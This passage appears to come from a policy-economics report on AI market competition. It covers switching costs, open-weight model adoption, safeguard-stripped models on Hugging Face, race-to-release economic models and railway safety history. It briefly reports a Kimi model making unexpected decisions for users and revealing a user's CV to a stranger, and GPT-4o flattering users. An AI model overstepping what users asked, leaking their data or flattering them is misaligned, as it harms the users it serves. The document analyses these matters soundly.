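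*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, found that people gradually develop ways of working with a particular model. A new model with similar abilities may therefore be worth less to them at first. A developer that abruptly replaces a model, or makes its filters much stricter, loses some of the familiarity that keeps these users from switching.

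Usage data creates a network effect, because each user can help improve the model for everyone else. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, weakens this advantage. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga doubts that copying answers is enough for long tasks, because small errors add up over many steps and the copied model hasn't learned to recover from them.

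### The price of moving a conversation

Switching suppliers partway through a long conversation has one cost that is easy to measure. A model needs the whole conversation as input each time the user sends a message. The current supplier usually keeps a processed copy of the earlier messages and charges much less to reuse it, but a new supplier has no copy, so it charges full price for the whole conversation on the first message after the switch.

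*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of sending identical text to a DeepSeek model that had a saved copy of it and to a Qwen model that didn't. The texts were 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens long (a token is a chunk of text, often shorter than a word), and each test was repeated 20 times. Moving to Qwen cost 1,225% more than staying with DeepSeek for the shortest text and 2,529% more for the longest.

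These large percentages amount to little money for one person. At the prices Lu and colleagues list, moving the longest text costs about three US cents, and at the $10 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable 5, it would cost about $2. A company with 10,000 long conversations under way might notice the expense. If DeepSeek had no saved copy of the text either, Qwen would be 44 to 47% cheaper, so the saved copy gives customers no reason to stay once it has expired.

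The experiment covered only two suppliers, both cheap, so the percentages may not apply to others. It also measured only what the supplier charges, and an agent working with a new model may make mistakes that cost far more than three cents.

### Software that stays with its supplier

When a developer retires a model, every application that uses it has to change. This is a good test of lock-in, because customers have to do some work even to stay with the same supplier. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 3,933 such changes in open-source applications, 2,236 of which named the new model. It found that 68 to 74% stayed with the same supplier, 16% added a second supplier, and 8% moved to another.

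About 7% of applications switched suppliers after a model was retired, whether or not their programmers had reported that the retirement broke something. Those who stayed may have been content with their supplier, or its next model may have been the easiest replacement. The applications were open-source projects, so large companies may behave differently.

A developer could probably add or remove safeguards in its next model without losing many of these applications, provided that the model still did the job. Only 11% of the changes added code to check the results, so many programmers might not notice at first that the new model refused more or fewer requests.

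Most applications also rely on a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines OpenRouter, where a customer with one account can send requests to more than 400 models. Although 70% of accounts had used at least two suppliers, only 35.8% of applications had used two or more models in the latest month of data.

Some applications stay on an old model even after its developer releases newer ones. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests to open-weight models through a Chinese service in late 2025 and found that Qwen2.5-72B was still in regular use after newer Qwen models had come out. One plausible reason is that companies had already tested their products with the old model and saw little point in testing them again with a new one.

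### Chat users who use several models

Chatbot users seem much less attached. Awan and colleagues analysed answers from 237 users in the second round of their survey. Of the 170 who gave complete answers on this point, 82.4% had used at least two AI models in the past six months, and 52.9% had used three or more.

These figures are probably too high for the general public, because the respondents came mainly from online technology communities and nearly 80% used AI daily. They also show little about how people divide their time, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day and tried Claude once in August counts the same as someone who uses both equally.

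Of the 69 ChatGPT subscribers in the survey, 43.5% said they would keep their plan if the price rose by 25%, 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor, and the rest said they would downgrade or stop using AI. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and switching usually takes more effort than answering a question. But a subscriber who already uses two chatbots can cancel one without learning a new one.

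Multi-homing, or using more than one model, both threatens and partly protects a constrained developer, because a user who gets a refusal can immediately ask another model but doesn't have to give up the first one. Awan and colleagues found that complaints about censorship were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude, although both were among the three products with the highest satisfaction.

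### How long new users stay

Two studies of OpenRouter followed users over time. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 100 trillion tokens and grouped users by the month they started using a model. Most groups shrank quickly. But about 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later, a far higher share than among people who started later.

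Aubakirova and colleagues explain this with Cinderella's slipper. When a model is the first to do a task well enough, the customers who needed it build their work around that model and stay. The pattern fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't see what users had asked for, so they couldn't check whether the loyal groups had solved a new problem. The first people to try a model may also be more committed users. Borri and colleagues found that experienced accounts stayed longer with a new model than inexperienced ones, which gives some support to this simpler explanation.

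Borri and colleagues also compared 6.9 million first uses of closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, with 11.5 million first uses of open-weight models. In the twelfth week, 5.4% of the accounts that had tried a closed model were still using it, compared with 4.8% for open-weight models. Retention looks much lower than in the best groups of the earlier study, partly because these figures cover all models and count activity over a week rather than a month.

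Open-weight models therefore attract more trials but don't seem to keep customers any better. If looser safeguards made users much more loyal, we might expect these models to keep more of them, although their lower quality could hide such an effect. Among the leading developers, Anthropic kept the largest share of new accounts into the twelfth week (12.8%) and Meta the smallest (6.4%). A reputation for caution evidently doesn't prevent good retention, but Claude's skill at writing code probably explains much of Anthropic's.

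### The fall in the leading labs' share

Taboga estimated how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to the closed models of four US companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four labs (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

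Use of the four labs' closed models grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months. In the last six of those months, it almost tripled, while use of all other models grew about sixteenfold. Those other models, which account for 77% of use, include closed models from other companies as well as open-weight models, some of them released by OpenAI and Google themselves.

A fall this steep can happen even if few customers leave, because in a fast-growing market old customers can stay while most new business goes elsewhere, as the theory of lock-in predicts. Taboga's totals don't show how much of the change came from customers switching and how much from new use.

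OpenRouter's data also overstate how easily customers switch. A developer with an account can often try a rival model by changing one name in the code, without a new contract or bill. People who want that freedom are more likely to sign up, while a bank with a long contract is more likely to buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company. If a customer tries Claude on OpenRouter, likes it and then buys it directly, that customer appears in OpenRouter's data as a lost user. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens.

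OpenRouter's data understates the success of open-weight models in one respect. It excludes use by companies that run the models on their own computers, as many do with small models.

The leading labs also look stronger by revenue than by tokens. An earlier estimate gave open-weight models about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens, but Borri and colleagues found that these models earned only about 15% of the revenue. Among businesses that buy access to models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market in 2025, according to figures from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Revenue matters more for a developer's survival, but a free model that earns nothing can still greatly affect safety, because the public's exposure to a model's safeguards depends more on how much the model is used.

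### Lower prices or looser safeguards

Customers might choose an open-weight model because it is cheaper or refuses less. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 52% of open-weight use on OpenRouter in 2025 was roleplay and storytelling, and another 15 to 20% was programming. They suggest that looser content filters are one reason people prefer open-weight models for fiction.

This is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. A program labelled about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each, and nobody asked users why they had chosen a model. Across all models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were for roleplaying games, and about 15% were labelled "adult". If open-weight roleplay had the same mix, adult content would make up about 8% of all open-weight use. The true figure could well be higher, since people who expect refusals would avoid the stricter models. But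 closed models still handled 42% of roleplay in late 2025, so most players must have found them usable. Long stories also use many tokens, which makes a cheap model attractive to someone paying for a hobby.

Looser safeguards seem to attract some users regardless of price. On LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers and pay for neither, Kireyev and Vitorino found that weaker open-source models could compete for people with risky prompts.

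For most business use, price looks more important than refusals. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading US model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Refusals would have to be frequent or very disruptive to outweigh savings like these, and most programmers seldom ask for anything a model would refuse.

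Small price differences seem to have little effect. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Cheap models are often worse, so this comparison doesn't show how much more a good model would be used if its price fell. Borri and colleagues followed the same models over time and also found that price changes had little effect in the short run. Customers may still switch models for a much larger discount, such as 90%.

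The type of work suggests that price also matters more for the recent growth. Roleplay accounted for about 33% of the use of Chinese open-weight models in 2025, and programming and technology for 39%. By April 2026, agents used roughly half of all tokens on OpenRouter. Agents use many tokens, so their owners have a strong reason to look for a cheaper model. But Aubakirova and colleagues' data end in November 2025, before the steep fall in the leading labs' share, so they can't show what caused the fall.

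### Chinese models in American companies

A joint investigation by the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, published on November 20, 2026, found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models for their low cost, near-leading performance and ease of customisation. Weaker safeguards were not among the reasons. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Companies might be reluctant to tell Congress that they wanted weaker safeguards, but that would also be an odd reason to choose a model for these tasks.

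IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures from Airbnb and DoorDash on their own use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a market share based on developers' revenue would miss all of this use.

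The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. DoorDash's evidence supports a milder version of this warning. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. That is a substantial obstacle to switching, but a company can replace a model without removing physical equipment, and six months is a short time to remain dependent on a supplier.

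The committees also warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. According to Taboga, Moonshot AI has already admitted that its model Kimi K3 could be too proactive and make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions were unclear. Security audits found that an earlier version of Kimi had revealed a user's CV to a stranger.

A company that runs an open-weight model itself also takes over responsibility for the safeguards. Airbnb has good reason to add filters that stop its assistant from revealing a guest's address, but much less reason to add filters that only protect people who don't use Airbnb. Its assistant probably has few opportunities to harm those people, but someone who downloads the same model to cause harm can do far more damage with it.

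### Versions with the safeguards removed

A skilled user can train the refusals out of an open-weight model because safety training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. Filters on the developer's servers don't come with the download, so they offer no protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that methods for preventing such retraining were still immature. It found some evidence that leaving harmful topics out of the training data works better, since the model then has less knowledge of those topics to recover.

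Altered versions are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of their use in cybercrime, identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17% of them as unsuitable for all audiences.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a different method and found 12,360 Hugging Face pages related to removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory. The copies could remain available even if Hugging Face took down the original. The study also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model.

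The number of people who use these models is much harder to measure. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. But one person can download a model many times, automated systems do so routinely, and a few very popular models can raise the average. Many users also only want something like a violent novel or a frank answer about drugs. The counts show that a determined person can easily get a model without safeguards, but they don't measure how much harm people do with one.

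### When market share and harm come apart

A constrained model can therefore hold nearly the whole market and still prevent very little misuse. Suppose a million people use AI, 100 of them want to commit fraud, and a constrained model with perfect safeguards has 95% of the market. If the fraudsters initially choose models in the same proportions as everyone else, it refuses 95 of them. If all 95 then move to a less constrained model that helps them, the constrained model keeps 94.99% of the market but has prevented no fraud.

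The result depends on how many offenders move and how useful the alternative is to them. Let $s$ be the constrained model's share, $q$ the chance that an offender moves after a refusal, and $a$ how much harm the alternative makes possible, where 1 means as much as the constrained model would without its safeguards. The fraction of the harm that remains is

$$H = a\,(1 - s + sq)$$

If every offender moves to the alternative, $q$ is 1 and the constrained model's market share has no effect on how much harm remains. If only 10% would move and the alternative is equally good, 14.5% of the harm remains when the constrained model has 95% of the market, and 55% remains when it has half.

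Market share should therefore matter most for impulsive misuse, because safeguards on the most popular product could prevent a good deal of it but very little planned crime. Many users in Kireyev's logs didn't leave after a refusal, and a teenager who asks his usual chatbot for a fake nude photograph of a classmate may likewise give up when it refuses. A criminal gang that expects to earn money from an attack will take the time to find another model.

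Even determined offenders can do less harm if the model they switch to is weaker. If 60% of them switch and the weaker model makes only half as much harm possible, 31% of the harm remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and the gap was shrinking. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of AI ability, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. General ability is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is, but these figures suggest that a lead lasts months rather than many years.

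A lead of a few months over open-weight models can still be valuable. If a constrained model can find a software flaw that no open-weight model can, defenders have time to repair it before attackers get the same help. This works only if defenders can use the model, so filters that block them are very damaging. The lead helps less against fake photographs, which open-weight models may already produce well enough.

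Large models are also difficult to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent powerful computers or use a company that hosts it, and that company can add filters, check identities and close accounts. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but are generally less capable.

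Hosts are a weaker safeguard than a single developer, because an offender can choose among them. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 29 hosting companies in their sample offered at least one DeepSeek model. They also note that hosts can apply different safety filters to the same model. If 23 of those 24 companies checked their customers carefully, an offender could still use the remaining one.

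## Why being first can make every developer release too early

If customers tend to stay with the first model that does their job well enough, a developer that stops to test may lose them to a rival that doesn't. Economists have built several mathematical models in which competition can make developers hurry even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. The economists disagree about whether more competitors make this worse and whether a greater danger would make developers more careful.

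### Release now or test first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe two companies that each have a new AI model and two periods in which to sell it. A company can release its model now, or spend the first period testing it and then decide. An unsafe model causes a disaster when it comes out. The company pays for part of the damage and withdraws the model. Five quantities determine what the companies do:

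- $\lambda$ is the chance that a model is unsafe.
- $L$ is the company's liability, meaning what it loses itself if its model causes a disaster. The unit is what a safe model earns in one period without competition.
- $\delta$ is the weight on the second period, which is 1 if both periods matter equally.
- $\rho$ is how closely the two models' risks are linked, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).
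- $k$ is the share of the market that a company keeps in the second period if it released first and its rival came later. It is always more than half.

Suppose the tests are perfect. A company that releases now while its rival tests can expect to earn in the first period

$$E = (1-\lambda) - \lambda L$$

If $E$ is positive, an untested release pays for itself immediately and both companies release. If $E$ is negative, a company may still release early to gain market share later. That gain is worth

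$$P = \delta(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The part between $\delta$ and the last bracket is the chance that both models are safe. Being first matters only in that case, because a company with the only safe model gets the whole second-period market whether or not it was first.

For example, suppose a safe model earns $1 billion a period, 10% of models are unsafe, a disaster costs the company $10 billion, $\delta$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.5. Then $E$ is −0.1, an expected loss of $100 million. If the first company keeps 70% of the market, $P$ is 0.171, or $171 million. Each company's expected profit over the two periods is then roughly:

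| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $540 million | $420 million |
| Test first | $470 million | $300 million |

A company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release untested models and each expects $420 million, instead of the $470 million it would have expected if both had tested.

The outcome changes if being first is worth less or a disaster costs the company more. Releasing early changes a company's profit by $E + P$ if its rival waits and by $E/2 + P$ if its rival also releases, because two companies that share the first-period market also share its expected loss. With the other numbers unchanged:

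| Later share of the first company ($k$) | Liability ($L$) | $E$ | $P$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | −0.1 | 0.171 | Both release now |
| 60% | 10 | −0.1 | 0.086 | Both release or both wait |
| 55% | 10 | −0.1 | 0.043 | Both wait |
| 70% | 13 | −0.4 | 0.171 | Both wait |

When $k$ is 60%, each company wants to do whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call a rush in this situation "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. A believable public promise to test could prevent it, since neither company would gain by breaking the promise if the other kept it. At 70%, a promise isn't enough, because a company that broke it would gain about $70 million. Preventing the rush would then require a penalty larger than that gain, imposed by a contract, a regulator or some other means.

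A rush is more likely when the two models' risks are more closely linked, because both models are more likely to be safe and to compete later. The effect is small when danger is rare. With a 10% chance of danger and $k$ at 70%, $P$ rises from 0.162 to 0.18 as $\rho$ goes from 0 to 1. With a 40% chance of danger, it rises from 0.072 to 0.12.

### When each company waits for the other

Competition can also make companies release later than is best for their own profits. If two companies build their models in much the same way, one company's release shows the other whether its own model is safe, so each has a reason to let the other take the risk. For example, OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users let rivals learn from the mistake without making it themselves.

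Suppose the risks are perfectly linked, the chance of danger is 15%, and tests catch an unsafe model only 70% of the time. Liability is still $10 billion, and the first company keeps only 55% of the market. By the formulas of Choi and colleagues, a company that releases alone expects to lose about $180 million, while the company that watches expects to earn about $380 million. Neither therefore goes first, and both rely on their imperfect tests. Each then expects to earn about $40 million, for a total of about $85 million. If one had released first, their expected total would have been about $200 million.

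The public may still be better off if both wait. The companies' profits reflect only the damage they pay for, and a disaster may do far more damage to other people. Choi and colleagues show that if the total harm is large enough and the two periods matter equally, society is better off when neither company releases in the first period.

Whether companies are more likely to rush or to wait too long depends on how dangerous the models are. If a disaster costs a company only as much as a safe model earns in one period and $k$ is 70%, the companies may rush when the chance of danger is between 50% and about 58%, and may wait too long when it is between about 58% and 73%. Above 73%, neither would release an untested model even if they could coordinate. These thresholds are very high because the assumed liability is so low.

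### How much a developer should pay for a disaster

Making a company pay for all the harm it causes seems like an obvious way to stop it from releasing too early. But a company also receives only part of the benefit of a good model, since its customers usually gain more than they pay. If it bore all the harm and received only part of the benefit, it would be too cautious. Choi and colleagues calculate that its liability should be

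$$L = \frac{D}{1+C}$$

where $D$ is the total harm of a disaster to society and $C$ is what customers gain from a safe model beyond what they pay. Both use the same unit as $L$. If customers gain $1 billion for each $1 billion that the company earns, and a disaster would do $20 billion of harm, the company should pay $10 billion. The company then bears half of the harm and receives half of the benefit, so it wants to release exactly when society would want it to.

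This is enough for a company without rivals. With two companies, the rule makes their joint interest match society's, but each can still gain at the other's expense by being first. In the first example, the $10 billion liability is exactly right for these values of $C$ and $D$, yet both companies rush. Liability would have to exceed about $12.4 billion to rule out a rush, but a developer without close rivals might then be too careful. At $13 billion, it would delay a model with an 8% chance of danger to test it, even though society would benefit more from immediate release.

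Choi and colleagues therefore suggest combining proper liability with measures that make being first less valuable, such as public support for open-weight models. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that fewer products share the same weaknesses. If these measures aren't enough, they think regulators may have to intervene directly.

The formula is hardest to apply to the worst disasters. If a disaster caused $2 trillion of harm, the company in the example should pay $1 trillion, which is more than most companies are worth. Victims may also be unable to prove which model harmed them. Liability is therefore more promising for a chatbot that leaks bank records than for a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

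### Whether more competitors make the race worse

In a race to build a more powerful AI, unlike a race to sell a finished one, a developer can neglect safety long before it has anything to release. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster but takes time.

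They find that when more companies share the same total resources, the companies spend more of that total on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though the winner should expect a net loss from building AGI.

Racing to build a dangerous AGI can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the winner earns $15 billion if all goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every company $100 billion, whether or not it won. The winner expects to lose $8 billion, so each company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose $20 billion, so it is better off racing for a chance at the prize, provided that its joining doesn't add much to the danger. Dziuda said in an article by her own public policy school,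 UChicago Harris (2026), that such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why they might sincerely want rules that slow everyone down.

The number of companies also affects what governments should do about resources such as computing power. Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they have room to spend more on both speed and safety, but with many, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting access to chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals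 should slow down too.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In this model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any developer goes past an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a disaster. The technology is most dangerous when there are two developers, and adding more makes it safer.

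Polborn's formula gives a lower risk of disaster when there are more developers. A developer with one rival can win by being slightly more reckless, while one with nine rivals would probably still lose, and a disaster is equally bad for it however many others are hurt. The following figures assume that a disaster is ten times as bad for a developer as winning is good. If a developer whose model is 10% more powerful than its only rival's has odds of about 1.3 to 1 of winning, the chance of disaster is 6.7% with two developers, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If the same advantage gives it odds of about 17 to 1, the chances are 42%, 32% and 21%. These are the best stable outcomes. It is also stable for everyone to drop all restrictions, since no developer can make the world safer by being careful alone.

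The two results conflict partly because Polborn assumes that another developer adds no danger unless it is more reckless than the rest. This could be roughly true if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of ability. It is less plausible for accidents, because a mistake or a stolen model is more likely with ten developers than with two. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a race in which each developer adds its own danger. Each developer may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

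In Gan's main example, a common limit on speed cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Without the limit, three developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three had to devote less of their computing power to making models more capable, this would take 69 months. But Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and sets the strength of competition so that the developers choose that speed. The example therefore isn't evidence that developers are racing this fast. It does suggest that one developer can't achieve much by slowing down alone, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

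The proposed remedies also conflict. Mergers would leave fewer companies racing, but more customers would depend on the same few models. More open-weight models would make being first less valuable, but anyone can remove those models' safeguards.

### How long a lead lasts

Rushing to release makes sense only if being first brings a lasting advantage. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect one. They cite usage data and switching costs, and point out that training the best models is so expensive that few companies can follow. They also argue that a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster.

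A developer can gain this last advantage without a public release, by using a new model in its own research while its safety team is still testing the version for customers. The advantage is therefore a reason to build a model first, and perhaps to neglect safety inside the company, but only a weak reason to sell the model early. The data advantage may also be modest. Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping.

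The AI market has examples both for and against a first-mover advantage. OpenAI was selling AI models before Anthropic, but Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic led among businesses in mid-2025. OpenAI had about 44% of the two companies' combined share of that market, less than the half it would have had without any first-mover advantage. Among consumers, it had around 90% or more of the two companies' weekly users. The products also differed in quality and purpose, so these shares don't isolate the effect of being first. Still, they suggest that developers have more reason to rush a consumer chatbot than a business product. The evidence on how long customers stay is also mixed.

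The length of the test also matters a great deal. In the first example, testing takes as long as the whole period of sales that follows it, so waiting is very expensive. Suppose instead that a safe model earns $1 billion a year and a perfect test takes six weeks. A company that skips the test expects to earn about $104 million in those weeks but takes a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, for an expected net loss of about $900 million. If being first brings 70% of the market, the lead is worth about $171 million a year. Both companies would be certain to rush only if the lead lasted more than five years, though fear of missing out could make them rush if it lasted more than two and a half.

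This is encouraging for developers who want to test for a few weeks, but only if they would bear the cost of a disaster. If the company would have to pay only $1 billion, an untested release would earn a small profit even in the first six weeks. Real tests also miss some dangers, which makes waiting less useful. But *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper by Qi, assumes that a model's quality improves with development time, so a company that waits may have a better product to sell.

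### Harm that nobody can undo

Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe model before it does more damage. OpenAI did roughly this when it restored the old version of GPT-4o within days. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack it has already helped someone carry out.

A company has more reason to test its model if it can't withdraw it after release and has to keep paying for the damage. In the first example, a company without rivals that released an untested model would expect to earn $800 million over the two periods if it could withdraw the model, but to lose $200 million if it couldn't. Developers of open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn, should therefore test especially carefully, but many of them will never have to pay for what other people do with their models.

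A disaster that ruins every developer changes the incentives again, because a careful company also suffers from its rival's mistake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when the risk is low and may either race or hold back when it is moderate. When the risk is high, all the stable outcomes of the kind the paper mainly studies involve holding back. Each company can see what the other is doing and knows that a race would endanger its own profits.

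Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. If a company can improve its models privately for months before releasing them, it can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. A developer that delays public releases but continues internal research at full speed may therefore do little to calm its competitors.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region", in which competitive pressure makes companies deploy AI as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Its model applies to races in which the winner gets a large prize and the others get very little, so a company has little to lose by racing. Several AI developers now earn billions of dollars, which is closer to the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. This could change if one developer's lead became permanent.

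### When one developer is more careful

The two companies in the first example are identical, but real developers differ in how much they fear a disaster. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and mention Anthropic's reputation for caution. To apply their equations to a more careful company, suppose a disaster would cost it $13 billion, perhaps because its reputation would suffer more, and would cost its rival $10 billion. The first company to release still keeps 70% of the market.

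The rival releases immediately, while the careful company tests its model first. If both models turn out to be safe, the careful company gets 30% of the market. If only the rival's model is unsafe, which has a 4.5% chance of happening, the careful company gets the whole market. Its expected profit is about $300 million, compared with $540 million for its rival. The careful company survives as the smaller of the two, but it would do worse if it released immediately too.

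This works because each company suffers the consequences of its own disasters. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a disaster harms everyone equally, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals gives up power without becoming any safer. It does better by loosening its restrictions until they match those of the least careful developer. A developer can therefore expect some reward for testing whether its model leaks customers' data, but it may get none for being the only one to delay a model that could help cause an epidemic.

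## Safer and more restricted products in earlier markets

Companies in other industries have also had to decide whether to sell a safer product that cost more, took longer or did less. Their experience shows which safeguards customers paid for and which spread only after pressure from elsewhere, though it can't be used to predict what will happen to AI models. The outcome depended mainly on who benefited from the restriction, what users gave up, how strong the network effects were, and what outside pressure companies faced.

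### Brakes and couplers on American railways

Brakemen stopped American freight trains in the 1880s by climbing along the tops of the cars and turning a hand brake on each one. To join two cars, a man stood between them and dropped a pin through an iron link as they came together. In 1889, coupling killed about 300 workers and injured about 6,800. Safer equipment already existed. George Westinghouse had patented an air brake in 1869 that let the driver stop the whole train from the locomotive, and several inventors had designed couplers that locked automatically.

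Railways quickly bought air brakes for passenger cars but not for freight cars, although the same company often owned both. In 1889, 92% of US passenger cars (23,540 of 25,665) had automatic air brakes, compared with less than 8% of freight cars, according to federal figures that Usselman (1984) cites in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*.

One likely reason is that passengers, unlike brakemen, were customers. Accidents to workers also cost employers little. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*.

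The other reason is a network effect. An air brake works only if an unbroken pipe connects its car to the locomotive, and railways constantly exchanged freight cars. In a 30-car train assembled in random order, if one car in ten has the brake, on average only about 0.1 cars will have working air brakes. If half the cars have it, the average is one, and if 90% have it, the average is between eight and nine. Crews could move the equipped cars to the front, but that took time. A railway that bought the brake early therefore paid the full price and got little benefit until the others followed.

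Western railways, which had steep mountain lines and closer ties to one another, adopted air brakes sooner. By 1891, between 75 and 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had them, according to Stanford University's *Corporate and Business Organization*. Couplers had the same compatibility problem, since each one had to fit the coupler on the next car. The Master Car-Builders' Association, an industry body, helped by adopting a standard outline that let different makers' couplers lock together, according to Webb's *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*.

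In 1893, Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required air brakes and automatic couplers on trains that crossed state lines. Aldrich notes that railways had already begun installing these devices after 1888 because they also raised productivity, and by the time the law passed, roughly a quarter of the railways' equipment had automatic couplers. The law gave every railway a deadline, so none had to wait for the others.

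Economists have suggested that the railways were right to delay adopting air brakes, because the brakes saved them far less money than steel rails, which had replaced iron on most American track without any law requiring it. Usselman accepts that this may be correct in hindsight. But railway managers' letters and public debates show that they didn't know how much the brakes would save, so he doubts that economics alone explains the delay.

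The law took full effect only in 1900. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety* explains that the government postponed it because railways couldn't afford to take unequipped cars out of service during a depression. By 1910, more than 98% of cars and locomotives had air brakes and 99.3% had automatic couplers, according to Webb.

Aldrich's figures suggest that the equipment worked. Between 1889 and 1901, annual deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen. Deaths from falling off cars or hitting overhead obstructions, the main dangers of hand braking, fell from 3.25 to 2.03. But deaths from all causes fell only from 8.52 to 7.35, so deaths from other causes must have risen. Railway deaths began to fall steadily only after 1910. By then, a 1908 federal law had raised the cost to a railway of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

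### Seat belts, airbags and the belief that safety doesn't sell

In 1949 the carmaker Nash installed seat belts in 40,000 cars, and a year later it found that owners had used only 1,000 of them. A seat belt should be easier to sell than a coupler because it protects the person who buys it, but many drivers believed they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car.

Ford tried much harder to sell safety with its 1956 models. It made stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel standard, sold seat belts and padding as extras, and set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. Chevrolet, which advertised power and racing wins, pulled ahead over the winter, and by March 1956 Ford had new advertisements without the safety theme. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford museum's description of one of the advertisements,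 *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

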